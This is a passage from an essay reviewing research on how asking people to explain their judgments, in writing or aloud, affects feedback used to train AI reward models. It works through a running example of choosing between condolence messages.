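Verbal overshadowing is now much better established than the jam result, but it is less relevant to feedback on AI systems. The witnesses had to remember a face they could no longer see, and there was a correct answer, whereas an annotator can usually reread both replies and may be giving her opinion. Still, the replication shows that putting an impression into words can affect a decision made moments later, and that a large effect can nearly vanish when the tasks are done in a different order.

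### When giving reasons helps

A judgment that changes when someone explains it isn't necessarily worse. Wilson and colleagues say that examining reasons could help someone who wants to overcome a fear of public speaking or a racial prejudice, and they insist they aren't attacking reflection in general. An annotator who instinctively distrusts a reply because of its dialect might drop her objection when she has to justify it. Whether longer reflection brings people closer to what they value is a separate question from how a short comment box affects their judgments.

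Reasons are also unlikely to mislead people when the relevant features are easy to name. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, where the few plausible reasons for liking one are probably the real ones. Even wrong reasons don't change the judgment if they favor the same option as the first reaction. If the woman says she likes the plain message because it is short, she will still choose it.

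Knowledge also seems to make people's judgments less likely to change when they explain them. In the poster study, students who had taken few art courses lowered their average rating of the paintings from 7.4 to 5.6 when they gave reasons, while those who had taken more courses barely changed theirs. This difference was only suggestive, since the data came from just 35 students. An earlier study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found a similar pattern for political attitudes. People who knew little about politics tended to think of reasons that conflicted with one another, so some of those reasons were more likely to conflict with their existing view.

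Expertise can mean experience or the ability to talk about it, however, and people may have one without the other. Leisti and Häkkinen (2017), in *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, describe a proposal by Dijkstra and colleagues that distinguishes the two:

| | Can describe what matters | Cannot describe what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Has a lot of experience | Explaining has no effect | Explaining makes judgments worse |
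| Has little experience | Explaining makes judgments better | Explaining has no effect |

If this is right, explaining is most likely to disturb the judgments of people like the woman, who has read messages from friends all her life but has no vocabulary for what makes them sound sincere. A new annotator with a detailed rulebook and little experience of the subject might benefit from explaining her choices. Asking for reasons would therefore be most likely to disturb values that are tacit.

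Leisti and Häkkinen found that explaining choices can be beneficial. In their first experiment, 102 students compared photographs with small defects in sharpness, graininess, colour or brightness, explaining their choices in one part of the session but not in the other. The researchers counted how often a student preferred photograph A to B, B to C and C to A, a circular pattern that suggests unstable preferences. Across their experiments, explaining didn't help when the task was completely new, but it helped people learn how much weight to give each defect and made their preferences more stable in the long run.

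This conflicts with other work, including *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, in which Nordgren and Dijksterhuis found that thinking too much made preferences less consistent. Leisti and Häkkinen point to the type of material to explain the difference. The defects in their photographs were inconspicuous but easy to name, so having to explain a choice directed attention to details people might have missed. By contrast, the differences between faces or works of art are obvious but hard to describe.

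More stable judgments aren't always better. An annotator who explains hundreds of choices might become consistent about the qualities she can name and stop responding to the others. Slightly blurred photographs may have few qualities beyond those she can name, but condolence messages have more.

### Asking for reasons before or after the choice

None of these experiments trained an AI system, so any implications for collecting feedback are inferences. Whether people judge or explain first probably matters most when they have a clear reaction but few words for it, as the woman does.

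Suppose the form asks her to list the strengths and weaknesses of each message before choosing. She writes that the long one acknowledges the friend's grief, gives kind advice and offers support. She writes that the plain one is short and admits that the writer doesn't know what to say. She looks at her two lists and picks the long message.

Her record would now satisfy a developer checking for careless annotators, because she has given specific reasons and her choice follows from them. But the students in the poster study were also highly consistent, and many of them apparently ended up with posters they liked less. If reasons shape the choice that follows, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either reflects what the person values. A reward model trained on her answers would learn to favour the stock phrases she dislikes, and held-out judgments from the same form wouldn't reveal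 the problem.

Now suppose the form asks for the choice first and saves it. She picks the plain message and then writes that it "sounds human". Her comment is still vague, but it comes too late to influence the choice.

Asking for the choice first does not make the explanation more accurate. *Magic at the marketplace* (2010) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then were secretly given the one they had rejected and asked to explain their choice. They detected no more than a third of the swaps. A rater may also want to change her choice after writing her comment. She may have noticed something important or talked herself out of a good judgment, so developers would do better to keep both answers than to overwrite the first.

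The protection is weaker when annotators judge many pairs in a row, as they usually do, because a comment that follows one choice comes before the next. If the woman justifies her first choice by saying that the message is short, she may start to look for short messages. Leisti and Häkkinen found that explaining had the same effect on stability whether participants did it during a choice or afterward, possibly because they carried what they had said into later choices in both cases.

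Developers could avoid this by collecting all the choices first and asking for reasons at the end, but the delay would probably make the explanations less accurate. Showing participants the messages again would help, though they would then be explaining a fresh reading rather than the original one. Developers could also collect choices from one group and explanations from another, but then nobody could compare a person's reasons with the choices that same person made without being asked to explain them.

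Developers could test this directly and fairly easily by randomly assigning annotators to choose without explaining, choose and then explain, or explain and then choose, using the same pairs of messages. If the third group chose differently from the first, asking for reasons beforehand would be changing the choices. If the second group's choices increasingly differed from the first group's as the session went on, explaining earlier choices would probably be affecting later ones. A few weeks later, the developers could ask everyone which messages they would actually send, to find out whether any change was for the worse.

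For some judgments, annotators should probably give their reasons before their ratings. An annotator checking a chatbot's advice about a drug may be impressed by a fluent answer and overlook a wrong dose. Writing down each claim would make her slow down and check it. When a reply has to be both correct and tactful, such as a message giving a patient bad news, developers could first ask the annotator which version she would rather receive, then ask her to check the facts in each.

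## How written explanations are turned into a training signal

Developers have to convert a written comment into scores or labels before a training algorithm can use it. Suppose the woman picks the plain condolence and writes, "The plain one sounds human. Nobody wants advice two days after a death." A machine can look for advice, which her second sentence mentions, but her first sentence doesn't name a feature it can look for.

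Developers can have a language model use a rater's written comment to score new replies, have it convert the comment into many pairwise choices, or attach the comment to the rater's original choice to show the reward model which feature mattered.

Earlier methods mostly used comments to improve particular outputs. Scheurer and colleagues had people criticise a model's outputs, had the model revise them, and then trained it on the revisions. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticised its own answers according to written principles. Later, researchers trained reward models to write a critique before giving a verdict. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of this work, notes that training often still reduces critiques to a single score or choice, losing much of their content.

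### Reading the comment and scoring new replies

The simplest method is to keep the comment as text. Developers put it in a language model's prompt with the user's request and a new reply, and ask the model to score the reply. A language model that scores new cases by reading what a person has said about their values is called a *verbal reward model*.

For example, the chatbot might draft a third message: "Thinking of you. There's a lasagne on your doorstep, no need to answer." Using the woman's comment, the model scores this message 6 out of 7 because it contains no advice and could have come from a friend. A fourth message, which suggests keeping a grief diary, gets a 2. Developers can then train the chatbot on these scores, as with any other reward model. The woman can also change the scores by editing her comment.

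*P-GenRM* (2026) prompts a language model to study a user's description of themselves and the replies they preferred in the past, then pick the better of two new replies and explain why the user would prefer it.

The woman's comment leaves the model a lot to decide. *JudgeProfile* (2026) recommends specifying which qualities a judge should put first and how it should resolve trade-offs between them. Her comment does neither, so it doesn't establish, for example, whether a warm message with one piece of advice is better than a cold message with none.

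### Turning one comment into many choices

Ten drafts of a condolence message form 45 pairs. A language model can read the woman's comment and mark the draft she would probably prefer in each pair, which produces 45 labels, compared with the one her own choice provided. Developers then fit a reward model to these labels as if she had made the choices herself.

These labels are less informative than 45 real choices because they all depend on the same reading of her comment. If the language model interprets "sounds human" as "chatty", it will repeat that mistake across pairs, and adding more labels won't average it out as it can with random errors.

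Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LILO*, used this method to find good settings for a system by trial and error. In one of their problems, the system controls the conditions in a room and has to make an office worker comfortable. It works as follows:

1. A language model asks the person about their goals, and the person answers in free text.
2. The system tries a batch of settings, picked at random the first time, and records the results.
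3. The language model asks about the results, and the person answers in writing.
4. The language model reads all the answers so far and labels up to 64 pairs of results with the one the person would prefer.
5. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses these labels to estimate how good each possible setting is and how uncertain that estimate is.
6. The system picks settings that look good, or uncertain enough that they might be, and returns to step 2.

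Kobalczyk and colleagues ran this for eight rounds in ten test environments, which combined five problems with different definitions of what the person wanted. The problems were room comfort, a standard mathematical test, two car-safety simulations and the design of a neural network.

LILO consistently found better settings than methods that used pairwise choices or exact scores, especially in the early rounds. A single message per round could be more useful than 8 to 16 pairwise choices. This is probably because a message like "I hate draughts, but humidity doesn't bother me" applies to every result, while a choice compares only two.

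The advantage shrank over the rounds as the other methods caught up, even more clearly in longer runs. A general statement of what someone wants helps rule out bad options quickly, but it may not help much in choosing between two good ones.

Converting the messages into pairwise labels also worked better than having the language model score each result. When Kobalczyk and colleagues let a language model propose the settings itself, its proposals were sometimes good at first but barely improved. These comparisons favour using the language model to interpret comments and leaving the rest to a statistical model.

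In these experiments, though, a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the feedback in place of a person. The researchers had given it a written description of its utility function, the formula that scores each result, so the preferences it explained were already in words rather than tacit. The woman has no such description of "sounds human" to consult.

In the main experiments, the same language model wrote and interpreted the messages, so it probably understood the words the same way in both roles. The competing methods had an unrealistic advantage too, because their choices and scores contained no mistakes. Even so, the figure of 8 to 16 shows how many choices a clear message can replace when someone already knows exactly what they want, so it can't be applied to real people's comments.

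### Using the comment to interpret a choice

Developers can also keep the woman's choice and use her comment to interpret it. This could help when two features always occur together, as warmth and brevity did in the earlier example.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for some toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model could fit the choices perfectly by rewarding red, but it would then score a small red box above a large blue one. The comment "because it picks up the large box" would identify size as the feature to reward.

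Their method, ReCouPLe, represents both the reason and each of the robot's attempts as lists of numbers, or vectors. The vector for the reason, ψ, gives a direction. The method splits the vector for an attempt, φ, into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it:

φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

A third vector, θ, represents the task. The attempt's score, φ·θ, is the sum of φ∥·θ, which is connected to the stated reason, and φ⊥·θ, which is connected to everything else. Training then encourages the reward model to account for the choice with the first part.

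Suppose a reward model scores the plain condolence 2 points higher than the long one, with 0.5 points coming from the absence of advice and 1.5 from other features such as brevity. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training would give her choice a probability of 88%, so it would change the model little. ReCouPLe also calculates the probability from the stated reason alone. A gap of 0.5 gives only 62%, so training increases the effect of advice on the score. The strict version of the method adds a penalty equal to the square of the remaining 1.5-point gap, or 2.25. This pushes the effect of everything else towards zero, so a long message without advice could score well.

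A less strict version only encourages the stated reason to account for more of the difference than everything else does. Both versions also limit how much of the total score can come from the stated reason, so the model doesn't lose all its other information about the task.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always the same colour within each task, and every choice came with the reason "the cube is larger". They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still preferred the right attempt at picking up a cube.

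| Training data | Accuracy with choices only | Accuracy with choices and reasons (strict version) |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, numerical data about the scene | 60% | 82% |
| Four tasks, numerical data about the scene | 71% | 77% |
| Two tasks, camera images | 17% | 71% |
| Four tasks, camera images | 53% | 96% |

Before the swap, all these models were at least 87% accurate. An accuracy of 17% afterwards means the model was mostly following colour. Adding tasks helped even without reasons, because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. But reasons didn't help everywhere. When the robot had to pull the larger cube, the strict version trained on four tasks with numerical data was 86% accurate, compared with 91% for choices alone.

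The method didn't need a reason for every choice. In the experiment with two tasks and numerical data, accuracy at picking up a cube fell only from 82% to 78% when three quarters of the reasons were missing. Phrasing the reason in 16 different ways raised accuracy to 87%. In another set of tasks, the reasons varied from one choice to the next and the misleading feature was the background colour. The less strict version of the method did better than the strict one on these tasks. After the colours changed, it was 79% accurate on one task and 90% on another, compared with 37% and 23% for models trained only on choices.

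Here too, a program rather than a person generated the reasons from the known reward, so they reflected what determined the choices. If a human annotator's reason is a confabulation, ReCouPLe will still train the reward model to rely on it. An ordinary reward model might make the same mistake, but the false reason makes it more likely.

The strict version has another problem with tacit values. It assumes that anything the woman didn't mention had no influence on her choice. That is right for the colour of a cube, but her choice may also express something she values and can't describe. By pushing the effect of features she didn't mention towards zero, the method could remove the information that makes choices useful. The less strict version should lose less of that information.

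Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested a related idea with people. A language model suggested reasons for choosing either option in many film pairs and moral dilemmas. It then condensed these reasons into ten named dimensions for each subject, such as "emotional depth" for films and "social harmony" for dilemmas. About 450 people each made 20 choices between films, and about 450 others each made 20 choices about dilemmas.

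After each choice, some participants saw three conclusions that the system might draw about them, for example that they love highly emotional films. One group could accept or remove each conclusion, and another could change its strength. The table shows how much these corrections improved predictions of held-out choices, compared with predictions that used the same people's choices and the same ten dimensions but no corrections.

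| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | +4.5 percentage points | −0.7 points (no detectable effect) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The corrections helped most when the system had data on only a few choices, and the benefit faded as it got more. LILO's advantage followed the same pattern, so written explanations may be most useful at the start with real people too.

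People accepted or removed conclusions about films, and they preferred the summaries of their taste that used these corrections. The corrections didn't improve predictions, so a description can appeal to the person it describes without helping to predict their choices.

The participants also corrected the system's words instead of writing their own. This should help people who find it easier to recognise a reason than to produce one. But if the language model had not suggested "sounds human" as a dimension, the woman could not have selected it.

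### Learning from critiques by real people

The largest collections of written explanations by real people contain critiques of chatbot replies. Developers use them to train a model to judge replies in general rather than to capture one person's values.

Many reward models now write a critique of two replies before picking the better one. Developers usually reward these models for picking the same reply as the annotators, regardless of the critique's content. Because there are only two possible answers, a model can easily pick the right one for a bad reason.

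*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A model picked the right one because it was better structured, but the human critic objected to historical errors in the other. In another example, a message to a friend who has lost his job, the model praised one reply's upbeat energy, while the human critic thought the reply minimised the friend's pain.

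Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found that when leading models correctly picked the better of two replies, 20 to 30% of their critiques were flawed. They counted a critique as flawed if its main arguments didn't overlap enough with those in the human critique. This measure may exaggerate the problem, since two people can prefer the same reply for different good reasons. To improve the critiques, they gave a model extra reward when it picked the right reply and its main arguments sufficiently matched the annotator's. They also trained a second model to predict this extra reward for pairs without a human critique.

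Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the detail by turning each human critique into a checklist. For the condolences, the checklist might say that the long message gives unwanted advice, that it uses stock phrases and that the plain message makes a definite offer. A second model checks whether a new critique covers each point correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong. The critique's score is

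2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + 2 × wrong)

A critique that covers two of the three points and omits the third scores 4/5, or 0.8. If it gets the third point wrong instead, it scores 4/6, or about 0.67.

Li and colleagues had 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a recorded choice. They trained a model to write checklists from the first group, then used it to produce checklists for the second. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two reward models of different sizes.

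| Training reward | 4-billion-parameter model | 12-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Correct picks, plus a single score for similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Correct picks, plus the checklist method | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Reducing the critiques to a single similarity score, as Wang and colleagues do, made almost no difference here. The extra detail in the checklists may not explain the whole improvement, because Li and colleagues also used them to help the model revise its critique when all its picks were wrong, and a stronger language model had written the example checklists. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 choices the same and varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000. Performance improved consistently as they added critiques, so the critiques contributed something that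 the choices did not.

The survey of complex feedback gives a lower estimate of how much text adds. It analyses HelpSteer3, the Nvidia dataset that supplied the human critiques for both of these projects. An individual's choice between two replies already contained most of the useful information for predicting which one most annotators preferred, and the text added little. This comparison favours choices, however, because the majority preference is itself made up of them. The text added much more information about how strongly people preferred a reply, about 0.9 bits beyond what the choice revealed. Written comments may therefore recover some of the information about strength that is lost in a pairwise choice.

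### Vague words and missing considerations

A language model may interpret a word in ways the writer doesn't expect. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) looked for pairs of words that changed a model's writing in similar ways, though people expected them to have different effects. When Llama 3 8B was asked for "enthusiastic" writing, the result was more dishonest than its ordinary writing 97% of the time. When the model edited text to be more "humorous", the text always became more demeaning.

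Jones and colleagues were looking for failures in small models that are now old, so these rates don't apply to typical words or current models. Still, "sounds human" can be misunderstood in many ways. A chatbot rewarded for sounding human might add spelling mistakes or pretend to have known the friend's father.

Comments also leave out things that matter to people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity, and then rated chatbot replies. Features they hadn't been asked about, including length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as strongly related to the ratings as features meant to represent the seven qualities.

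People's stated general priorities didn't predict how much they rewarded length. But people who had asked for shorter answers in a written comment, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. A concrete remark like "Nobody wants advice two days after a death" is therefore probably more useful than a statement that empathy matters to her.

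Part of the mismatch between priorities and ratings may come from how the researchers measured each quality. People who valued a quality favoured chatbots that other people considered strong on it, but not replies that scored well on the researchers' automatic measures. A developer who turns "empathy" into a count of sympathetic words could make the same error.

Knowing more about each person also did little to improve predictions. Personal information added at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's ratings together. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, which made it hard to estimate what any one of them wanted.

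Asking about more qualities doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of predicting people's satisfaction with computer-generated images. A reward model trained directly on people's overall ratings did better than models that first estimated up to twelve named qualities and then combined them. Another AI system supplied the scores for those qualities, so its errors may explain some of the difference. In a controlled test where the researchers knew all the relevant qualities, the detailed scores did help.

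### Filling the gaps with assumptions

A language model has to score every reply, including those the woman's comment doesn't address. It fills the gaps with assumptions about what people usually like. She never said that a condolence shouldn't insult the dead man, but the model will mark down a message that does.

A language model's assumptions about what people care about are often a useful starting point. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, using ten dimensions proposed by a language model, without corrections from participants, raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films compared with ten random directions. Participants' corrections added less than this.

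The assumptions become a problem when someone's tastes are unusual. The woman and her friend may swear a lot, and "This is so bloody unfair" might be what the friend would want to read. A model that penalizes swearing in condolences would give it a low score, and the developers might think the low score came from her comment.

A model can also apply a comment where it doesn't belong. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user whose stored profile mentioned a love of lively gatherings at home. When the user wanted to buy something for a moody cat, the chatbot became much more likely to use words about reunions and a lively atmosphere. The woman's comment could similarly lower the score of a reply that advises someone who asked how to arrange a funeral.

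Developers can detect gap-filling by comparing predictions made with and without the person's text. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a language model to predict people's ratings. One received a description of the rater's values, and the other received no information about the rater. They then tested both copies on people whose ratings they had not used in training. Training both copies matters because otherwise the description might improve predictions only by clarifying the task.

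The measure compares the probabilities that the two copies give to people's actual answers. If the copy without the woman's comment gives each of her choices a probability of 80% and the copy with it gives 85%, the comment adds log₂(0.85 / 0.80), or about 0.09 bits per choice. Most of the 85% comes from what the model would have predicted for anyone.

In the four larger datasets that Sorensen and colleagues used, the descriptions significantly improved predictions. Examples of a person's past ratings helped more, but the descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information in those examples. However, a language model wrote the descriptions from the ratings, so the result shows how much a good paragraph about someone's values can contain, but not whether that person could have written it.

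*The Quine Test* (2026) shows why the comparison without text is necessary. Language models wrote descriptions of their own preferences. Fresh copies of the author and other models then read each description and answered 110 forced-choice questions. The fresh copies matched the author's choices more closely than the other models did, even when they hadn't read the description, because they were already similar to the author. Without the no-text comparison, their closer match would have looked like evidence that the description worked.

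Even if the woman's comment improves predictions, the model may learn from it only that people in general dislike canned sympathy. Developers can check this by replacing her comment with an outsider's guess at her reasons, as in Nisbett and Wilson's control.

Testing the model on all her choices, or on pairs the developers selected in advance because people often disagree about them, would be fairer than testing it only on the choices it gets wrong without her comment. On those choices, any change in the model's predictions can only increase its accuracy, even if the change is random.

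Developers can also test the model by changing the comment to say that people welcome advice after a death. The model should then start to prefer messages with advice. If its predictions stay the same, it is relying on its own assumptions.

In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 10,794 judgments from a public site where people compare chatbots. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that favoured the first reply and another that favoured the second. GPT-4.1 picked the reply that fitted the criteria 92% of the time, and a much smaller model trained for this task did so 97% of the time. Jia and colleagues concluded that general-purpose language models used as judges had a significant bias of their own. The test was also fairly easy, because GPT-4o was given both replies when it wrote the criteria,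 whereas a person's comment about earlier replies will rarely fit a new pair so closely.

With simulated users, researchers can cancel out a judge's bias. *APM* (2026) proposes deciding at random whether each simulated user likes or dislikes a given quality. A judge's constant preference for formal writing will then raise and lower scores equally often, so a chatbot that ignores the user's history will score zero on average. Developers can't randomise real people's tastes, but they can recruit people who disagree with one another and check whether each person's comment moves the predictions towards that person's choices.

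The developers can also test her comment one sentence at a time. Removing "Nobody wants advice two days after a death" should change the scores of messages that give advice. If removing "The plain one sounds human" changes nothing, the model has learned nothing from that sentence, and they will need to collect more of her choices or ask her a better question.

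## What changes when people speak instead of write

If the developers learn too little from the woman's written comment, they could record her talking as she chooses between the condolence messages. She would then be speaking instead of typing, and reporting her thoughts during the judgment instead of explaining it afterwards. Developers can make either change without the other, as these invented examples show.

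| | Reporting thoughts while choosing | Explaining the choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | "A journey... oh no. 'I'll ring you tomorrow.' Yes, that." | "I went for the plain one because, I don't know, it sounds human." |
| Typing | Notes she types as she reads: "journey, ugh" | "It sounds human" |

Psychologists have mostly studied the effects of reporting and explaining thoughts, while survey researchers have compared speech with typing.

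### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of talk. At Level 1, people say words that are already in their heads, such as the digits in a sum. At Level 2, they put something nonverbal, such as an image, into words. At Level 3, they have to do extra mental work, such as reporting only certain kinds of thought or coming up with reasons for what they did. Ericsson and Simon argued that talking alters people's thinking only if it makes them attend to something they would otherwise have ignored.

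"Why did you pick that one?" is a Level 3 question. Someone who never had a reason in mind has to infer one. Ericsson and Simon explained many of the inaccurate reports in earlier research this way. They had the same worry about general questions at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", which people have to answer by piecing together whatever they recall.

Thinking aloud takes some practice, since people are used to talking to someone. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) recommends warming up with problems like 24 × 36, during which people say things like "carry the 2" and "let's see". These fragments leave out much of what people know and do. When people explain their thinking to a listener, they produce fuller sentences and correct themselves. They also tend to work in a more orderly way, because an orderly method is easier to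 describe. This often improves their performance, but the researcher no longer learns how they would have worked in silence.

*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) summarises a meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011). Simply voicing thoughts had no overall effect on performance, but having to explain them or give other additional information improved it.

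However, thinking aloud can help on some tasks and hurt on others even if its average effect is zero. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students do four kinds of task, either silently or while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students had to pick the bet with the higher average payoff, for example between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. It lowered accuracy by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads, perhaps because talking made it harder to remember the running total. It had no detectable effect on accuracy for anagrams or visual puzzles.

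Each figure comes from only six students per condition, so the effect sizes are uncertain. The result for bets is still a concern, because comparing two options is the closest of the four tasks to what annotators do, and Ericsson and Simon's theory predicted no change in accuracy on that task.

Russo and colleagues also asked students to recall their thoughts immediately after solving each problem. If the think-aloud recordings are accurate, students in all four tasks forgot many of their thoughts or reported ones they hadn't had. Even a short wait could therefore make the woman's account of her choice less accurate.

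All these tasks had correct answers, unlike choosing a condolence message, so the evidence can't show whether thinking aloud would change which message she prefers. It does suggest that developers should ask her to say whatever comes to mind rather than justify her choice, since asking for written reasons can also change a preference.

### Spoken and typed answers to the same questions

Survey experiments isolate the effect of speech by asking everyone the same questions and randomly assigning people to type or record their answers. In *We Need to Talk*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza (2024) did this in three Italian surveys about artificial intelligence, public policy and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, collecting 7,766 usable answers.

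| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 11 words | 25 words |
| Average informativeness (1 to 10) | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Answers rated highly informative | 12.2% | 21.5% |
| People who completed the survey | 98% | 65% |

ChatGPT rated how informative the answers were. The researchers told it to ignore length and look for reasoning, examples and complexity, but a longer answer has more room for all of these. A separate analysis, which used human coders as well as AI, provides better evidence. It examined answers about when people should be allowed to retire. People who typed were more likely to propose one rule for everyone, while people who spoke were more likely to say that it should depend on someone's job or circumstances. At least some of the extra words therefore added content.

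People who spoke were also about 3 percentage points more likely to mention personal experience, compared with an overall average of 8%. This might help capture tacit values. If the woman mentioned a card that had annoyed her after her own mother died, the developers would have an example to learn from as well as the phrase "sounds human".

The gains were smaller in an American experiment with 1,461 people and nine questions, which Landesvatter (2024) describes in *Methods for the Classification of Data from Open-Ended Questions in Surveys*. Spoken answers averaged 27.9 words and typed ones 22.6, and the difference was statistically significant for five questions. Spoken answers covered slightly more topics on all nine.

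They also had slightly higher *entropy* on all nine questions, by about 0.1 to 0.6 bits. Entropy measures how varied the words in an answer are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's words that are word i. An answer of 16 different words has an entropy of 4 bits, and one of 20 different words has 4.3 bits. Someone can therefore raise the entropy by talking longer, even if the extra words reveal nothing about their opinion. An earlier conference abstract on this comparison, *Open-Ended Survey Questions*, measured similarity between answers instead of entropy and described the results on information as mixed.

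People were also less likely to answer when asked to speak. On average, only 47% of the people Landesvatter asked to record an answer did so, compared with 99% of those who could type one. The spoken answers were longer, but speech still produced fewer words overall, with about 1,300 for every 100 people asked a question, compared with about 2,200 for typing.

Gavras, Höhne and colleagues (2022), in *Innovating the collection of open-ended answers*, had similar trouble in Germany, where about 45% of the people they asked to speak dropped out, compared with 13% of those they asked to type. Those who stayed in the spoken group still skipped about a quarter of the questions. Gavras and colleagues conclude that spoken answers are more spontaneous and typed ones more deliberate, partly because people can edit what they type. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the answers' length, vocabulary,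 sentiment and topics, which are only indirect evidence of how people came up with their answers.

Letting people choose doesn't solve the problem, because most choose to type. *Expanding Survey Response Options* (Revilla and Couper, 2026) describes a Dutch experiment by Meitinger and colleagues in which 94% chose to type. In their own Spanish experiment, Revilla and Couper asked some people to dictate or record an answer and offered a text box only if they tried to skip the question. Fewer of these people answered than of those who could only type, but their answers generally covered more themes.

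Refusals could also skew whose values a chatbot learns. In the Italian surveys, men, people who hadn't retired and people comfortable with technology were slightly more likely to stay in the survey if they had to speak. Paying annotators to record themselves may reduce refusals, but people who dislike hearing their own voice might still say less.

### Whether longer answers predict judgments better

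A longer answer is useful to a reward model only if it improves predictions of what the person will prefer. In an earlier Spanish experiment that Revilla and Couper describe, Android users who recorded their answers elaborated more than those who typed, but didn't provide new information. If the woman spent a minute repeating in different words that the long message was "a bit much", the developers would learn little more than from a five-word comment.

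A little evidence favours speech. Gavras and Höhne scored how positive or negative people's answers were, and the scores from spoken answers had somewhat higher criterion validity than those from written ones, meaning they agreed more closely with a separate measure they ought to match. But such a score might capture how strongly someone feels without revealing what they value.

A larger test has been registered, but its registry entry lists no published results. Galasso and Nannicini (2025), in *The Predictive Validity of Audio and Text Responses to Open-Ended Survey Questions*, planned to have about 2,000 people speak or type their answers, then examine how well the answers predicted their attitudes and behaviour towards immigrants. The measures included how people shared money with recipients of different ethnicities and which neighbourhoods they would choose to live in. Half the participants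 would also see their answer, or a transcript of it, and could then revise it. This could show whether people remove personal details once they see them in writing.

Even a positive result would concern attitudes towards immigrants, not judgments of chatbot replies. To test speech on the condolences, developers could randomly assign people to type or record their reasons, give each person's words to the same verbal reward model, and compare its accuracy on held-out judgments. They would need to include people who refused to speak in the comparison, perhaps by using the model's predictions without a comment. Otherwise, speech could look better only because the most talkative people stayed.

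### Learning from people's thoughts as they choose

Until recently, researchers rarely collected many think-aloud recordings because someone had to transcribe and interpret them. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this work in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They asked 640 people to think aloud while trying to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a diagram of the steps the person had tried.

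Two researchers took 8 hours and 15 minutes on average to code 50 attempts by hand. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 usable attempts in under two hours for $74. Its diagrams overlapped considerably with the researchers' diagrams, but less than the researchers' diagrams overlapped with each other. Newer models would probably do better, but they can't recover thoughts that people don't say aloud. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of the original 6,400 attempts because the transcripts contained nothing relevant, even though the software reminded people to keep talking.

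The study also included 60 people who were not told to think aloud. They solved 53% of the problems, compared with 49% for people thinking aloud on the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud made people about seven seconds slower, but it didn't change which problems were easy or hard. Solving an arithmetic puzzle involves steps that a transcript can record, whereas the woman may go straight from reading a message to disliking it.

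In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used transcripts to predict choices. Their 72 participants talked through their reasoning before each of 19 choices between risky options. For each person, a language model repeatedly wrote small programs that might explain the choices, either from the choices alone or from the choices and transcripts together. The researchers then measured how well the programs fitted ten choices the language model hadn't seen.

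Transcripts improved the fit for 43 of the 72 participants (59.7%). Chance could plausibly produce that split, but the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The researchers also used the ten choices to decide which programs to keep and improve, so the choices weren't a completely fresh test. This was true both with and without transcripts, so it doesn't obviously favour either condition.

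For 69.4% of participants, the transcripts also led to a different type of program. Many programs had compared the two options directly, but the new ones more often calculated an overall value for each option first. Transcripts might therefore help capture tacit values, since several explanations can fit the same choices, as with warmth and brevity in the condolences. But some of these changes may have nothing to do with the transcripts, because repeated searches using only choices might also produce different types of program. And because people spoke before choosing, the programs may describe how they choose when they have to talk, which Russo and colleagues found can differ from how they choose in silence.

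The study by Xie and colleagues comes close to training a reward model on spoken reflection, but its programs predicted one person's choices between gambles, while a reward model has to score new text. Developers could try the same approach with chatbot replies by giving a language model a person's choices between replies and what they said while choosing, then testing whether the spoken comments improve its predictions of other choices.

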